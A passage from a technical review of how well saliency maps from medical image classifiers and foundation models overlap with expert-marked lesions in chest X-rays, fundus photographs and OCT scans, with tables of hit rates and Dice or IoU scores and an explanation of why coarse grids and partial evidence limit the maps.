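| Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

The DenseNet's hit rate on the benchmark findings is 35% below the radiologists'. This is close to the 29% gap in Saporta and colleagues' study, although Chapagai and colleagues used a single network from another hospital and pooled all findings instead of averaging across them. The agreement makes it unlikely that the gap is specific to one classifier.

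According to Qiu, the median reference outline in CheXlocalize covers 19.4% of the X-ray, so a point placed at random would fall inside an outline of that size about one time in five. The DenseNet's 0.575 is well above that. The transformer's 0.381 is less impressive, especially since random guesses restricted to the chest would score higher than guesses made anywhere on the X-ray.

The transformer's score may reflect Grad-CAM, which doesn't suit transformers, more than the network itself. One result from Stanford supports this. On findings that the classifier called present, the DenseNet's hit rate rose from 0.541 to 0.687, as one would expect if it had recognised the lesion, while the transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151. Chapagai and colleagues did not measure hit rates for LIME or SHAP, so it's unclear whether the transformer would have scored higher with another kind of map.

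Although the hit rate was low in Hanoi, the classifier's average area under the ROC curve was higher there (0.893) than at NIH (0.829) on the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare. The two sites also have different findings to locate. The Hanoi images include many cases of pleural thickening, for which the DenseNet's hit rate was only 0.053, while its hit rate for cardiomegaly at NIH was 0.964.

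Enlarged hearts may also have raised the overall hit rate in Hanoi, where they made up 309 of the 1,243 findings. If the DenseNet hit them as often there as at NIH, it hit only about 12% of the other findings. Its rate for hearts may have been lower in Hanoi, which would make its rate for the other findings somewhat higher.

### Two other ways of scoring, with opposite impressions

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, measured how much of a map's total value falls inside the radiologists' boxes. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks, using 15,000 training images from VinDr-CXR and boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even when the diagnosis was correct, the highest share inside the boxes was 0.153, so about 85% of the map's value was outside them.

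This result is better than it sounds, because a map with the same value everywhere would score only the box's share of the image, which is about 8% for ChestX-ray14. If the boxes in VinDr-CXR are of similar size, the best maps score roughly twice as high as a uniform map, which is still weak localisation. The team mapped only the class with the highest prediction, so the result also excludes pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis.

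A system developed in Thailand appears to do far better. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports results for 4,549 cases marked by radiologists and covering six conditions. Although the classifier was trained only on image-level labels, its maps located 77.9% of the lesions on average, with 0.58 wrongly marked regions per image. The share located ranged from 63.6% for pneumothorax to 89.2% for lung opacity.

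The stated criterion for finding a lesion is an IoU of 0.5, but the nodule results don't fit the usual definition of IoU. The maps found 83.4% of nodules, yet on average only 13% of the highlighted area overlapped the nodule. If 83.4% of nodules had reached an IoU of 0.5, at least half of each highlighted region would have been nodule in those cases, and the average overlap could hardly have been below about 40%. The criterion was probably more lenient, such as the share of the lesion that the map covers, which a region several times the size of a nodule can easily meet. The Thai maps may well direct a doctor to the right part of the lung, but the 77.9% doesn't show that they outline lesions better than the maps in other studies.

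### Maps from chest foundation models

Newer systems often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data and then used for many tasks. One common kind for chest X-rays is the vision-language model, which learns from X-rays paired with text such as radiology reports. Given an X-ray and the name of a disease, it calculates how well the two match. It can also compare the text with each part of the image, which gives a map for any finding a user can describe.

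*XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such models, dating from 2021 to 2024, on seven sets of X-rays with 12,601 cases and 36 findings. On ChestX-ray14, CLIP, which was trained on everyday images and captions, had an average hit rate of 7.4%. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures from biomedical papers, averaged 9.1%. The five models trained specifically on chest X-rays averaged between 31.3% and 61.6%. CARZero scored highest on this and every other set, but it averaged only 33.4% on CheXlocalize.

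Models that classified diseases better also tended to have higher hit rates. Luo and colleagues found that one measure accounted for 92% of the variation in the other. But they compared only seven models, two of which were poor at both tasks, so this mostly shows that training on chest X-rays improves both. A model that recognises a particular disease may still fail to point to it. On VinDr-CXR, they found that the models classified pneumothorax, calcification and nodules or masses well, but CARZero's hit rates for them were only 33%, 26% and 38%.

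Other foundation models learn from X-rays without any text or disease labels. Qiu used one trained on 520,000 X-rays to map unusual areas, and PACE combines this map with the class activation map. The method compares each patch with the patch in the same position on 1,000 other X-rays and gives it a high value if it looks different. The map doesn't depend on the disease, so a patient with both a nodule and an effusion gets the same map for each.

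Even so, on its own it scored about as well as standard saliency maps. At an IoU cut-off of 0.1 on ChestX-ray14, its average accuracy over eight findings was 0.504, compared with 0.484 for class activation maps and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. However, Qiu had used the same boxes to develop the method. The result depended heavily on the foundation model. With another model trained on X-rays, the method scored 0.323. With one trained on everyday photographs, it scored 0.141, far below the 0.362 scored by a box of the same size at the centre of the image.

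Qiu's map contains no information about how any classifier reached its diagnosis, but it matches the radiologists' boxes about as well as maps that do. So an overlap score of this size is poor evidence that a map is faithful.

#### Models that answer questions and write reports

The latest systems answer written questions about an X-ray or draft a report, and their developers can produce maps for those answers too. Harrison.Rad 1.5, a radiology model from July 2026, offers three kinds of map, one adapted from Grad-CAM. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the maps "should not be read as a direct delineation of pathology". The developers test localisation on chest X-rays against the MS-CXR boxes, but the two radiologists in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues rated fewer than half of those boxes accurate.

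*CheXthought* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps with where radiologists directed their attention while reading 300 X-rays. The average correlation over ten findings was 0.083, or almost none. The researchers then trained the model on the radiologists' attention as well, and the correlation fell to −0.004. This is a looser test than comparing a map with an outline of the disease, because radiologists also examine healthy areas to rule disease out. But the result suggests that training a model on radiologists' attention won't necessarily make its maps match where they looked.

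A low score on any of these tests could mean that the model relied on something other than the lesion. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* describes a test that rules this out. The researchers edited the X-rays and kept only cases in which changing the region marked by an expert changed the model's answer. A faithful map should mark that region in those cases, but maps from the 11 methods they tried on six models often missed it.

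### Which findings do the maps locate?

Luo and colleagues' results for individual findings show the same broad pattern as the older studies. The table gives hit rates for CARZero and, on ChestX-ray14, for the much weaker BiomedCLIP. A dash marks findings that are not among the ten CheXlocalize covers.

| Finding | BiomedCLIP, ChestX-ray14 boxes | CARZero, ChestX-ray14 boxes | CARZero, CheXlocalize outlines |
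|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Pneumonia | 13% | 75% | – |
| Infiltration (a hazy opacity) | 5% | 75% | – |
| Mass | 7% | 66% | – |
| Pleural effusion | 1% | 60% | 23% |
| Atelectasis | 3% | 51% | 14% |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 43% | 18% |
| Nodule | 0% | 24% | – |

Cardiomegaly is the only finding with a consistently high hit rate, but it is also the easiest to hit by chance. BiomedCLIP's map peaks inside the box for 42% of enlarged hearts, even though the model locates almost nothing else. In Qiu's position null, guessed boxes did as well as the maps, so a high score for cardiomegaly is weak evidence that a method works.

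Pleural effusion has a lower hit rate but offers better evidence that maps can find disease. An effusion can be on either side of the chest, so a map can provide information that a guess lacks. In Qiu's test of class activation maps on DenseNet-121, effusion alone accounted for 46% of the maps' total lead over the best guessed boxes. The figure for Grad-CAM was 33%. However, CARZero fell from 60% to 23% between the two collections, which is a reason for caution, although the collections differ in their patients as well as their annotations.

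Saliency maps probably locate pneumonia less well than their scores suggest. CARZero's hit rate on the RSNA Pneumonia dataset was 84%, but pneumonia boxes tend to be large and in similar places, which is why Arun and colleagues' average map did so well on them. In Qiu's test, class activation maps did no better than the guessed boxes for pneumonia. Luo and colleagues don't report how well a guess would score, so we can't tell how much of the 84% comes from the image.

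Saliency maps locate nodules poorly in almost every study, and the Thai result is an exception only if highlighting a region much larger than the nodule counts as finding it. Size is only part of the explanation, because the same models located masses, which are larger, far more often but still missed about a third of them at best. The maps are also unreliable for pleural thickening and support devices.

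For pneumothorax, the hit rate depends heavily on the reference annotation. CARZero hit 43% of the boxes in ChestX-ray14 but only 5.6% of the outlines in the SIIM-ACR set, whose images come from the same collection. The two sets don't contain the same patients, but the normal lung inside the boxes probably explains much of the difference. The CheXlocalize test set has only 11 cases of pneumothorax, too few to settle the question. CARZero hit two of them (18%), while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90%.

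## Do saliency maps find lesions in fundus photographs and OCT scans?

Saliency maps usually mark some of the lesions in a diseased retina and miss many others. On fundus photographs, where many lesions are only a few pixels wide, the maps overlap poorly with ophthalmologists' outlines of the lesions. They seem to match fluid on OCT scans better, although that result comes from a single study of 52 slices.

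### Fourteen methods on two eye diseases

Ayhan and colleagues carried out the fullest early test. For each of two diseases, they trained an ensemble of five networks for each of three network types and averaged the maps within each ensemble. Their main comparison used two older types, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. These ensembles detected diabetic retinopathy with 85.6% and 86.9% accuracy on photographs from other collections, and active neovascular macular degeneration with 91.2% and 92.9% accuracy on OCT test slices.

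The team computed maps with 14 methods and compared them with the outlines by Dice loss, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. They published the average losses only as curves. The loss axis starts at 0.70 for fundus photographs and 0.50 for OCT slices, which suggests that even the best methods had average Dice scores (1 minus the loss) no higher than about 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

They did publish the differences between methods, averaged over the two types of network. Guided Backprop had the lowest loss for both diseases, and the table shows how much higher the loss was for some of the other methods.

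| Method | Extra Dice loss, fundus photographs | Extra Dice loss, OCT slices |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.009 (not significant) | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.102 |
| LRP with the ε-rule | 0.062 | 0.043 (not significant) |
| Plain gradient | 0.068 | 0.156 |
| Deconvnet | 0.128 | 0.226 |

On the photographs, only SmoothGrad matched Guided Backprop. On the OCT scans, SmoothGrad was significantly worse, while five variants of LRP and the related technique Deep Taylor decomposition did about as well as Guided Backprop.

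The overlap and the gaps between methods also varied with the type of network, most clearly with EfficientNet, the third and newest type. Guided Backprop depends on ReLU units, but EfficientNet uses a smoother function. On EfficientNet, Guided Backprop lost its clear lead for both diseases, and the LRP variants did worst of all. EfficientNet was about as accurate as the older networks (86.3% and 92.1%), so a hospital that switched to it could not have told from the accuracy that the quality of its usual maps had changed. SmoothGrad's results on EfficientNet are harder to compare because memory limits forced the team to average 16 noisy copies of each photograph instead of 256.

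Guided Backprop's lead also calls for caution because the method can produce nearly the same map whichever class it is explaining. Ayhan and colleagues suggest that the network's final layers, which make the decision, have little influence on Guided Backprop's maps. If so, some of the overlap could arise because the method traces small, sharp details, and microaneurysms are small and sharp. Tracing is probably not the whole explanation, since the networks' output fell when the regions Guided Backprop had marked were replaced with noise.

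### Which lesions the maps marked

The fundus maps highlighted small lesions, mainly microaneurysms and hard exudates, more than large ones, but marked them incompletely. They often missed large soft exudates and haemorrhages or covered only part of them, and some very large haemorrhages were almost entirely dark on the maps.

A doctor looking for the most obvious damage would probably do the reverse, but this makes sense given the training. The networks only had to separate healthy retinas from diseased ones, and microaneurysms appear in the mildest disease as well as the worst. A few of them are enough to classify an image correctly, and responding to a large haemorrhage as well would hardly reduce the loss. A map could therefore show accurately what the network uses and still miss most of the diseased area.

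Methods also differed in what they marked, even on the same network. Guided Backprop almost always highlighted lesions, especially microaneurysms and haemorrhages. SmoothGrad often highlighted blood vessels and found fewer lesions, which tended to be exudates. A doctor would find Guided Backprop's maps much more useful, but the two methods' average Dice losses differed by only 0.009. Ayhan and colleagues explain that the methods made errors in different places, and that their own processing of the maps had enlarged the marks over tiny lesions, which reduced Guided Backprop's advantage.

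On OCT scans, the methods highlighted more similar areas, probably because there was only one kind of lesion to find. The maps marked small pockets of fluid most reliably, but tended to follow the edges of large ones.

### Why the scoring favours the maps

Ayhan and colleagues scored a map only if every network in the comparison had classified the image correctly. On OCT, they first set aside two disputed slices, and this rule then removed 19 of the remaining 71. They reasoned sensibly that a map for a wrong answer may mislead, but a doctor in a clinic doesn't know which answers are wrong. The 52 slices left were presumably the easier ones.

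The rule removed none of the 81 fundus photographs, because all the networks had recognised disease in every one. The team attribute this to how severe and widespread the lesions were. The fundus results therefore apply more to advanced disease than to the early disease that screening programmes most need to catch.

The processing also helped the maps, because the team had tuned the size of the bright area on the same outlines used to score the maps. The best setting varied a good deal, so a hospital with no outlines of its own would have to guess it. On ResNet50, Guided Backprop did best when the map's total brightness was limited to about 6% of the maximum possible on photographs and about 3% on OCT slices. For Deconvnet on photographs, the best limit was 20%.

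The tuning lowered the scores for microaneurysms and hard exudates. The team tuned the maps on all the outlines together, so large lesions had the most influence on the chosen setting, which made the marks over these two types of lesion too big.

Despite these advantages, Ayhan and colleagues advise against using saliency maps to locate lesions, particularly when the aim is to find all of them. They worry that in screening, a sparse map could lead someone to overlook the tiny lesions that are the first sign of disease. They suggest trying coarser maps such as Grad-CAM, which they had not tested.

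### A coarser test with a different winner

Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) had already tested Grad-CAM on the same 81 photographs in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*. They compared ten methods on VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3 networks, which they trained on 68,074 photographs to grade retinopathy.

Their score asks only whether a map points to the right parts of the retina. It works in four steps:

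1. Lay a grid of 10 by 10 cells over the photograph.
2. Add up the lesion pixels in each cell, and keep the 15 cells with the highest totals.
3. Add up the map's values in each cell, and again keep the top 15.
4. Count the cells that appear in both lists and divide by 15, or by the number of cells that contain any lesion if there are fewer than 15.

In the second step, a microaneurysm pixel counts about 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel. Without this weighting, microaneurysms would hardly affect the result, because they make up only 1% of the outlined pixels. Haemorrhages make up 47%, hard exudates 44% and soft exudates 8%.

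The scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. Grad-CAM on VGG16 scored highest, with about half of the cells that its map ranked highest also among the most diseased. All the combinations did significantly better than a random map, which should score about 0.15 because it picks 15 cells out of 100. But if the round retina fills about 79 of the 100 cells, as a circle inside a square does, guessing only within the retina would score about 0.19, which is close to the lowest score.

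Van Craenendonck and colleagues also used the outlines to tune their maps, choosing the network layer for Grad-CAM and the settings for LRP. They tuned on 54 photographs and tested on another 27. The best combination scored 0.51 on the tuning set and 0.48 on the test set, so tuning had inflated the result only slightly. Ayhan and colleagues' tuning may also have had only a slight effect, but they adjusted something different and held out no images.

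| Lesion type | Best combination | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | Guided Backprop on ResNet50 | 0.42 |
| Soft exudates | SmoothGrad on ResNet50 | 0.29 |
| All types together, weighted | Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 0.51 |

These results fit those of Ayhan and colleagues quite well. Guided Backprop was again good at finding microaneurysms, SmoothGrad again highlighted exudates, and one of the lowest-scoring maps missed a large haemorrhage. The best method overall differs partly because only one of the two studies included Grad-CAM. The grid also suits Grad-CAM. Each cell is about 45 pixels wide, so a blurry patch around a lesion does not lower the score as long as it stays within the cell.

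### The same test at each stage of disease

Only one of the 54 tuning photographs showed mild retinopathy. In *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported results for each stage of retinopathy separately. They trained 16 networks from four families on photographs from six Chinese hospitals. At least two ophthalmologists had outlined the lesions on each photograph. The researchers computed maps with seven methods, kept the brightest 10% of pixels in each map, and measured Dice and pixel recall.

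The table gives scores for the best network at each stage, averaged over the five methods the team evaluated. The last two columns are rough estimates. If a map always highlights a tenth of the image, the diseased share of the image is 0.1 × D / (2R − D), where R is the map's recall and D is its Dice score. That share determines the highest Dice score any such map could reach.

| Stage | Best network | Recall | Dice | Diseased share of image | Highest possible Dice |
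|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | VGG19 | 0.511 | 0.025 | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Moderate | VGG19 | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.6% | 0.11 |
| Severe | VGG16 | 0.366 | 0.104 | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Proliferative | VGG16 | 0.277 | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.47 |

Recall was lower in more advanced disease. The maps covered about half of the lesion area in mild disease and just over a quarter in proliferative disease. Dice was nevertheless five times as high in proliferative disease, because the lesions were larger. In mild disease, even a map that covered every lesion would have had a Dice score of only about 0.05, because almost all of the highlighted tenth would be healthy retina.

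Random highlighting would have a recall of 0.10, so the best maps contain information about where the lesions are. The worst are close to chance. EfficientNet-B3's maps had a recall of 0.136 in proliferative disease.

VGG networks did best at every stage, as they had in Van Craenendonck and colleagues' study, and EfficientNets generally did worst. Zhang and colleagues think VGG did well because its simple chain of layers passes information back to the image more cleanly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

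The study's main weakness is its size. The team chose five "representative" photographs per stage, with little visual noise, from the same collection that supplied the training images. They considered Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM unstable, because covering the regions these methods marked had erratic effects on the networks' output, and left both out of the overlap scores. Yet they used Score-CAM in another experiment, where they pasted between 6 and 14 microaneurysms into a healthy photograph and saw the map concentrate on them as the number grew. Pasting in lesions is a good idea because the team knows exactly what changed in the image, but they used only one photograph for each type of lesion and judged the maps by eye.

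### OCT scans: expert ratings and retinal layers

Among the OCT studies here, only Ayhan and colleagues compared maps with outlines of fluid, using 52 slices. Rim, Lee and colleagues, in *Detection of Features Associated with Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, instead asked ten retina specialists to rate the maps. They made the maps by applying Guided Grad-CAM to a VGG16 network that separated diseased scans from normal ones. The specialists saw 120 scans in groups of three and rated from 1 to 5 how well the maps reflected the lesions.

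| Sign on the scan | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detachment of the retinal pigment epithelium | 4.8 |
| Subretinal fluid | 4.5 |
| Intraretinal cysts | 3.6 |
| Two or more signs together | 3.1 |

Ten raters are far better than one, and they agreed closely, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 around the average rating for detachments. But the researchers had picked the scans as clear examples of each sign, and many patients have several signs at once. The specialists were neutral about the maps for scans with several signs. Rim and colleagues accept that the maps did not highlight mixed lesions well enough, but still conclude that the network bases its answers on signs of disease.

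Newer work tries to keep OCT saliency maps inside the retina. An OCT slice also shows the gel in front of the retina and the tissue behind it, and a map can highlight either. In *SAIL*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to outline the layers of the retina, then trained it to recognise disease using the features it had learned from outlining as well as the usual ones. They did not change the methods that produce the maps.

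For diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, Grad-CAM on SAIL placed 81.6% of its map's total value on retinal tissue. The best ordinary network was more than 25 points lower, so over 40% of its map's value lay outside the retina. Some of that is probably blur, since Grad-CAM's cells can be large compared with the thin band of the retina. But smaller cells alone don't explain SAIL's lead, because a version of SAIL that combined the two kinds of features by multiplying them scored only 51.3%.

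Chang and colleagues state that this score does not test whether a map highlights the lesion. A map spread evenly over the whole retina would get 100%. As direct evidence on lesions, they show only one example scan per disease.

Restricting a map to the right anatomy can also improve its score without changing the classifier. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) compared maps with experts' marks of abnormal vessels and lost capillaries in 11 eyes. The paper's new model can highlight only vessels or the gaps between them, as appropriate. When the researchers erased everything else from ordinary networks' maps, those maps also scored higher, and some came close to the new model on abnormal vessels. A higher score from an anatomical restriction may therefore be poor evidence that a classifier recognises disease well.

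### Maps from foundation models

Foundation models now classify retinal images very well, but there is little evidence on whether their maps find lesions. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) adapted three models trained on general images (DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer) to retinopathy. It compared their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with the IDRiD outlines. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and features cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

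The best models reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.920 on photographs from another collection. The average Dice score for all lesions combined was about 0.13. A high Dice score would have been difficult partly because the team shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, even a large microaneurysm is less than two pixels wide, and CLIP divides the image into only a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The training labels were also rough, because both eyes of a patient received the same label even if only one was diseased.

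Unlike these models, RETFound was trained specifically on retinas, using about 1.6 million retinal images. In the SAIL study, it had the highest accuracy on the hospital's own scans, with an area under the ROC curve of 98.1% for macular oedema. But an ordinary ResNet kept more of its map inside the retina, and RETFound's results changed greatly from one version of Grad-CAM to another. RETFound is a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM suits these networks poorly, so the problems may be due more to the method than to the model.

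Other studies of RETFound rely on chosen examples. *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* shows maps for representative cases, and two senior specialists judged the patterns plausible whenever the diagnosis was correct. For diabetic retinopathy, the maps highlighted the back of the eye and the areas around the main vessels, which together take up much of a fundus photograph. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) presents a RETFound map of one healthy photograph as qualitative evidence, and its high values are spread over broad regions. None of these studies scored RETFound's maps against outlines of lesions.

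Example maps can mislead even when nobody intends it. Van Craenendonck and colleagues printed their two best and two worst maps. In each of the best two, 11 of the 15 top cells matched, a score of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.51. A reader who saw only the best two would greatly overestimate the method.

### Many tiny lesions against a few large ones

The same error lowers an overlap score far more for a small target than for a large one, so the lower scores on retinal images don't show that maps work worse there than on chest X-rays. If a map marks a region that extends four pixels too far on every side, the Dice score is 0.20 for a microaneurysm four pixels wide and 0.92 for a heart 100 pixels wide, treated as a square.

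Scores for fundus photographs also combine several kinds of lesion. A chest X-ray classifier has a separate map for each finding, such as a nodule or an effusion, and researchers compare each map with the outline of that finding. A classifier for diabetic retinopathy has a single map, which they compare with the outlines of all four types of lesion together. Since microaneurysms make up 1% of the outlined pixels, a map that marked every microaneurysm and nothing else would have a Dice score of 0.02. A map that marked all the other lesions and no microaneurysms would score 0.99, although it would be blank for a patient with early disease, whose only lesions are microaneurysms.

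Large targets inflate the hit rate, which is why *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) added IoU to its comparison. A lucky hit is less likely on a fundus photograph, where lesions may cover 3% of the image or less, than on a chest X-ray from CheXlocalize, where the typical outline covers about 19%. But a hit on a fundus photograph is less informative about the patient, because the map only has to peak on one lesion, even if the retina has 30.

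The area under the ROC curve is misleadingly high for small lesions, especially microaneurysms. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* describes a model trained directly on lesion outlines, with a separate map for each type of lesion. For microaneurysms in one of its test sets, the area under the curve was 0.952, although the lesions typically covered only 0.027% of the image. A map that highlighted every microaneurysm along with 5% of the healthy pixels would score higher, at 0.975, even though only about one in 186 of its highlighted pixels would be diseased.

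Guessing the same location every time would seldom find the lesions in fundus photographs, because they can appear almost anywhere on the retina. Such a guess would work better on chest X-rays, and it may also work better on OCT scans. The fluid in neovascular macular degeneration tends to collect near the centre of the retina, so an average of the ophthalmologist's outlines might match a new patient's fluid fairly well. Ayhan and colleagues did not compare their maps with such an average, so the fluid's usual position alone could explain some of the better overlap on OCT.

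## Why do maps spread beyond lesions or cover only part of them?

Maps spread beyond lesions mainly because networks compute them on a coarse grid. The maps miss parts of lesions because a classifier can reach a diagnosis from only some of the evidence. Both problems can occur in the same image, with a wide patch over a small lesion and nothing over a larger one nearby.

### How large a grid cell is

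A DenseNet-121 halves the width of its grid five times, which turns a 320-pixel X-ray into a 10 by 10 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide. If the film is 35 centimetres wide, one cell covers 3.5 by 3.5 centimetres. A nodule is by definition at most 3 centimetres across, so it is always smaller than a cell. A cell has about 16 times the area of a nodule 1 centimetre across.

Enlarging the grid to the size of the X-ray spreads the values further. A single bright cell among dark ones becomes a peak that fades to zero 32 pixels from its centre, so it brightens a square of 7 by 7 centimetres. Bilinear interpolation never creates a new peak between cell centres, so the map's highest point can be in only 100 places. A 1-centimetre nodule contains one of them about 6% of the time. Most such nodules would count as misses in the pointing game even if the right cell were always the brightest.

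Radiologists' boxes are a little easier for a map to match. *CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) reports that the median nodule box in ChestX-ray14 covers 0.5% of the image. That is half a cell on a 10 by 10 grid, and a quarter of a cell on the 7 by 7 grid that a DenseNet-121 computes from a 224-pixel image.

Microaneurysms are a much harder case. A network that shrinks its grid by the same factor turns a 512-pixel fundus photograph into 16 by 16 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. Even a large microaneurysm is only about four pixels wide in a photograph of this size, so it covers about 16 pixels. A map that marks only the right cell still marks about 64 times the area of the lesion.

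### The limit on IoU

Suppose a map's region has ρ times the area of the lesion L, with ρ at least 1. The area they share cannot be larger than the lesion, and the area they cover together cannot be smaller than the region. Therefore

IoU ≤ |L| / (ρ|L|) = 1/ρ

One full cell over a microaneurysm has an IoU of at most 1/64, or 0.016, and it reaches this limit only if it contains the whole lesion.

Qiu measured ρ for boxes drawn around standard maps at half their range.

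| Map | Collection | Median ρ | Highest possible IoU at that ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | ChestX-ray14 | 5.92 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | ChestX-ray14 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| Class activation map | CheXlocalize | 3.56 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | CheXlocalize | 1.40 | 0.71 |

These medians exclude boxes that missed the finding completely, because Qiu could calculate ρ only where the two boxes overlapped. On ChestX-ray14, at least half of the Grad-CAM boxes that overlapped a finding were too large relative to it to reach an IoU of 0.5, however well centred they were.

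Coarse cells explain only part of the spread. A typical reference box covers about 8% of the X-ray, or four cells of a 7 by 7 grid, so a map could fit it fairly well. A box with 5.92 times that area covers about 24 cells. The threshold contributes, since a higher one gives smaller boxes. Receptive fields probably contribute too, because cells around a lesion can also respond to it. Training doesn't penalize the spread, because the classifier's score depends on the average of the map, and 24 cells with a value of 1 have the same average as four cells with a value of 6.

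### Small, thin and scattered lesions

Saporta and colleagues measured how the overlap (IoU) between Grad-CAM and the radiologists' outlines changed with the size and shape of the finding. They rescaled each size or shape feature to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate straight line for each, so the slope is the predicted change in IoU from the feature's lowest value to its highest.

| Feature of the radiologists' outline | Change in IoU | 95% confidence interval |
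|---|---|---|
| Size, as a share of the image | +0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation (length divided by width of the tightest rectangle around it) | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irregular outline (share of that rectangle left empty) | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
| Number of separate lesions | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.010 |

The number of lesions had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Size, elongation and irregularity also predicted how far Grad-CAM fell behind the human benchmark, so the results don't just reflect how hard it is for anyone to match a small or thin outline. The coefficients can't be added, because each regression used only one feature and many findings are both thin and irregular.

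The grid explains why thin findings score poorly. If a pneumothorax 14 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide runs along a row of four cells, it fills 14 of their 49 square centimetres. Marking all four cells gives an IoU of 0.29, and marking fewer gives a lower IoU. A square finding with the same area, centred on a single cell, could reach 0.88.

The team inspected the maps with a radiologist and saw that separate lesions often merged into one large patch. Interpolation makes this likely for lesions in neighbouring cells, since it fills the space between two equally bright cells with the same brightness. The enlarged map shows a gap only if a darker cell lies between them. Merging may have had little effect on IoU, because filling the gap between two large lesions adds relatively little area, but it would matter much more to a doctor trying to tell one nodule from two.

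### How processing makes tiny lesions swell

Gradient methods give every pixel its own value, so a coarse grid can't be why their maps spread. Ayhan and colleagues found their raw maps too sparse to read, so they brightened the faint values, which made the maps spread.

A brightness limit that suits large lesions is far too high for small ones. The limit that worked best for Guided Backprop on ResNet50 was about 6% of the maximum total brightness, which equals about 15,700 fully bright pixels on a 512 × 512 photograph. A retina whose only lesions are ten large microaneurysms has about 160 diseased pixels. Nearly all the added brightness would therefore fall on healthy retina, starting with the faint values around each lesion.

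The processed maps of OCT slices also highlighted small pockets of subretinal fluid together with the area around them. Without the processing, though, a doctor might not have noticed the marks.

### Why a classifier needs only part of the disease

Networks are trained to diagnose correctly, and once a network is confident in a correct diagnosis, using more evidence barely lowers its training loss. If it already gives a diseased retina a 0.98 probability of disease, its loss on that image is 0.02, so learning to respond to every remaining lesion could lower the loss by at most that much. This would explain why the fundus maps of Ayhan and colleagues missed large haemorrhages, and why Zhang and colleagues' maps covered a smaller share of the lesions in more advanced retinopathy.

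If any of several sets of lesions is enough for a diagnosis, networks can reach that diagnosis using different sets. For example, five InceptionV3 networks were 88 to 92% accurate on OCT test slices. On one slice with both intraretinal and subretinal fluid, all five responded to the upper end of a large intraretinal pocket. The first network's map hardly marked the subretinal fluid, while the fifth's highlighted it.

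A classifier can also use just part of a single lesion. This may be why the OCT maps covered small pockets of fluid well but left a hole in the middle of large ones. A band five pixels wide just inside the edge of the fluid fills 97% of a round pocket 12 pixels across, but only 31% of one 60 pixels across. If a network responded only to that band, its map of the larger pocket would have an IoU of 0.31 even though every pixel it marked was diseased.

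The edge of a large fluid pocket is probably more useful for diagnosis than its interior, which is evenly dark, much like the gel in front of the retina. The boundary shows that there is fluid within the tissue. Ayhan and colleagues point to similar behaviour in breast screening, where networks recognised soft-tissue lesions by their boundaries without relying on the interior. However, the saliency methods may cause some of the hollowness in the maps, because gradients tend to be strong at edges.

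### Do finer grids and larger images help?

Both help with small lesions but can make maps of large findings worse. Statheros and colleagues compared their network, CLARiTy, with published results for ThoraX-PriorNet, an earlier method that takes its maps from a DenseNet-121. The table gives the share of reference boxes in ChestX-ray14 for which at least one predicted box reached an IoU of 0.3.

| Method | Image width | Nodule | Mass | Cardiomegaly |
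|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThoraX-PriorNet | 224 pixels | 0.000 | 0.212 | 0.986 |
| ThoraX-PriorNet | 512 pixels | 0.165 | 0.506 | 0.795 |
| CLARiTy | 224 pixels | 0.308 | 0.558 | 1.000 |
| CLARiTy | 512 pixels | 0.564 | 0.558 | 1.000 |

CLARiTy is a vision transformer with a separate class token for each finding. It divides a 224-pixel X-ray into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each about as large as the median nodule box, and a 512-pixel X-ray into a 32 by 32 grid. The map for a finding shows how strongly its token attended to each patch in the last few layers. The network also predicts where in the body the finding can occur, such as the lungs for a nodule, and sets the map to zero everywhere else. It learned these regions from outlines of normal anatomy, not of disease.

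Software then draws boxes using settings chosen separately for each finding. Statheros and colleagues fitted these settings on half of the annotated X-rays and tested them on the other half. At the stricter IoU cut-off of 0.5, the 224-pixel version scored 0.154 on nodules and the 512-pixel version scored 0.231. No earlier method in their comparison exceeded 0.013.

The improvement is large, but the test half contained only 39 nodules, so these scores mean CLARiTy located six and nine of them. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 39 is roughly 7% to 30%. The measure also doesn't penalise extra boxes, and the 224-pixel version drew an average of 1.8 unmatched boxes per nodule.

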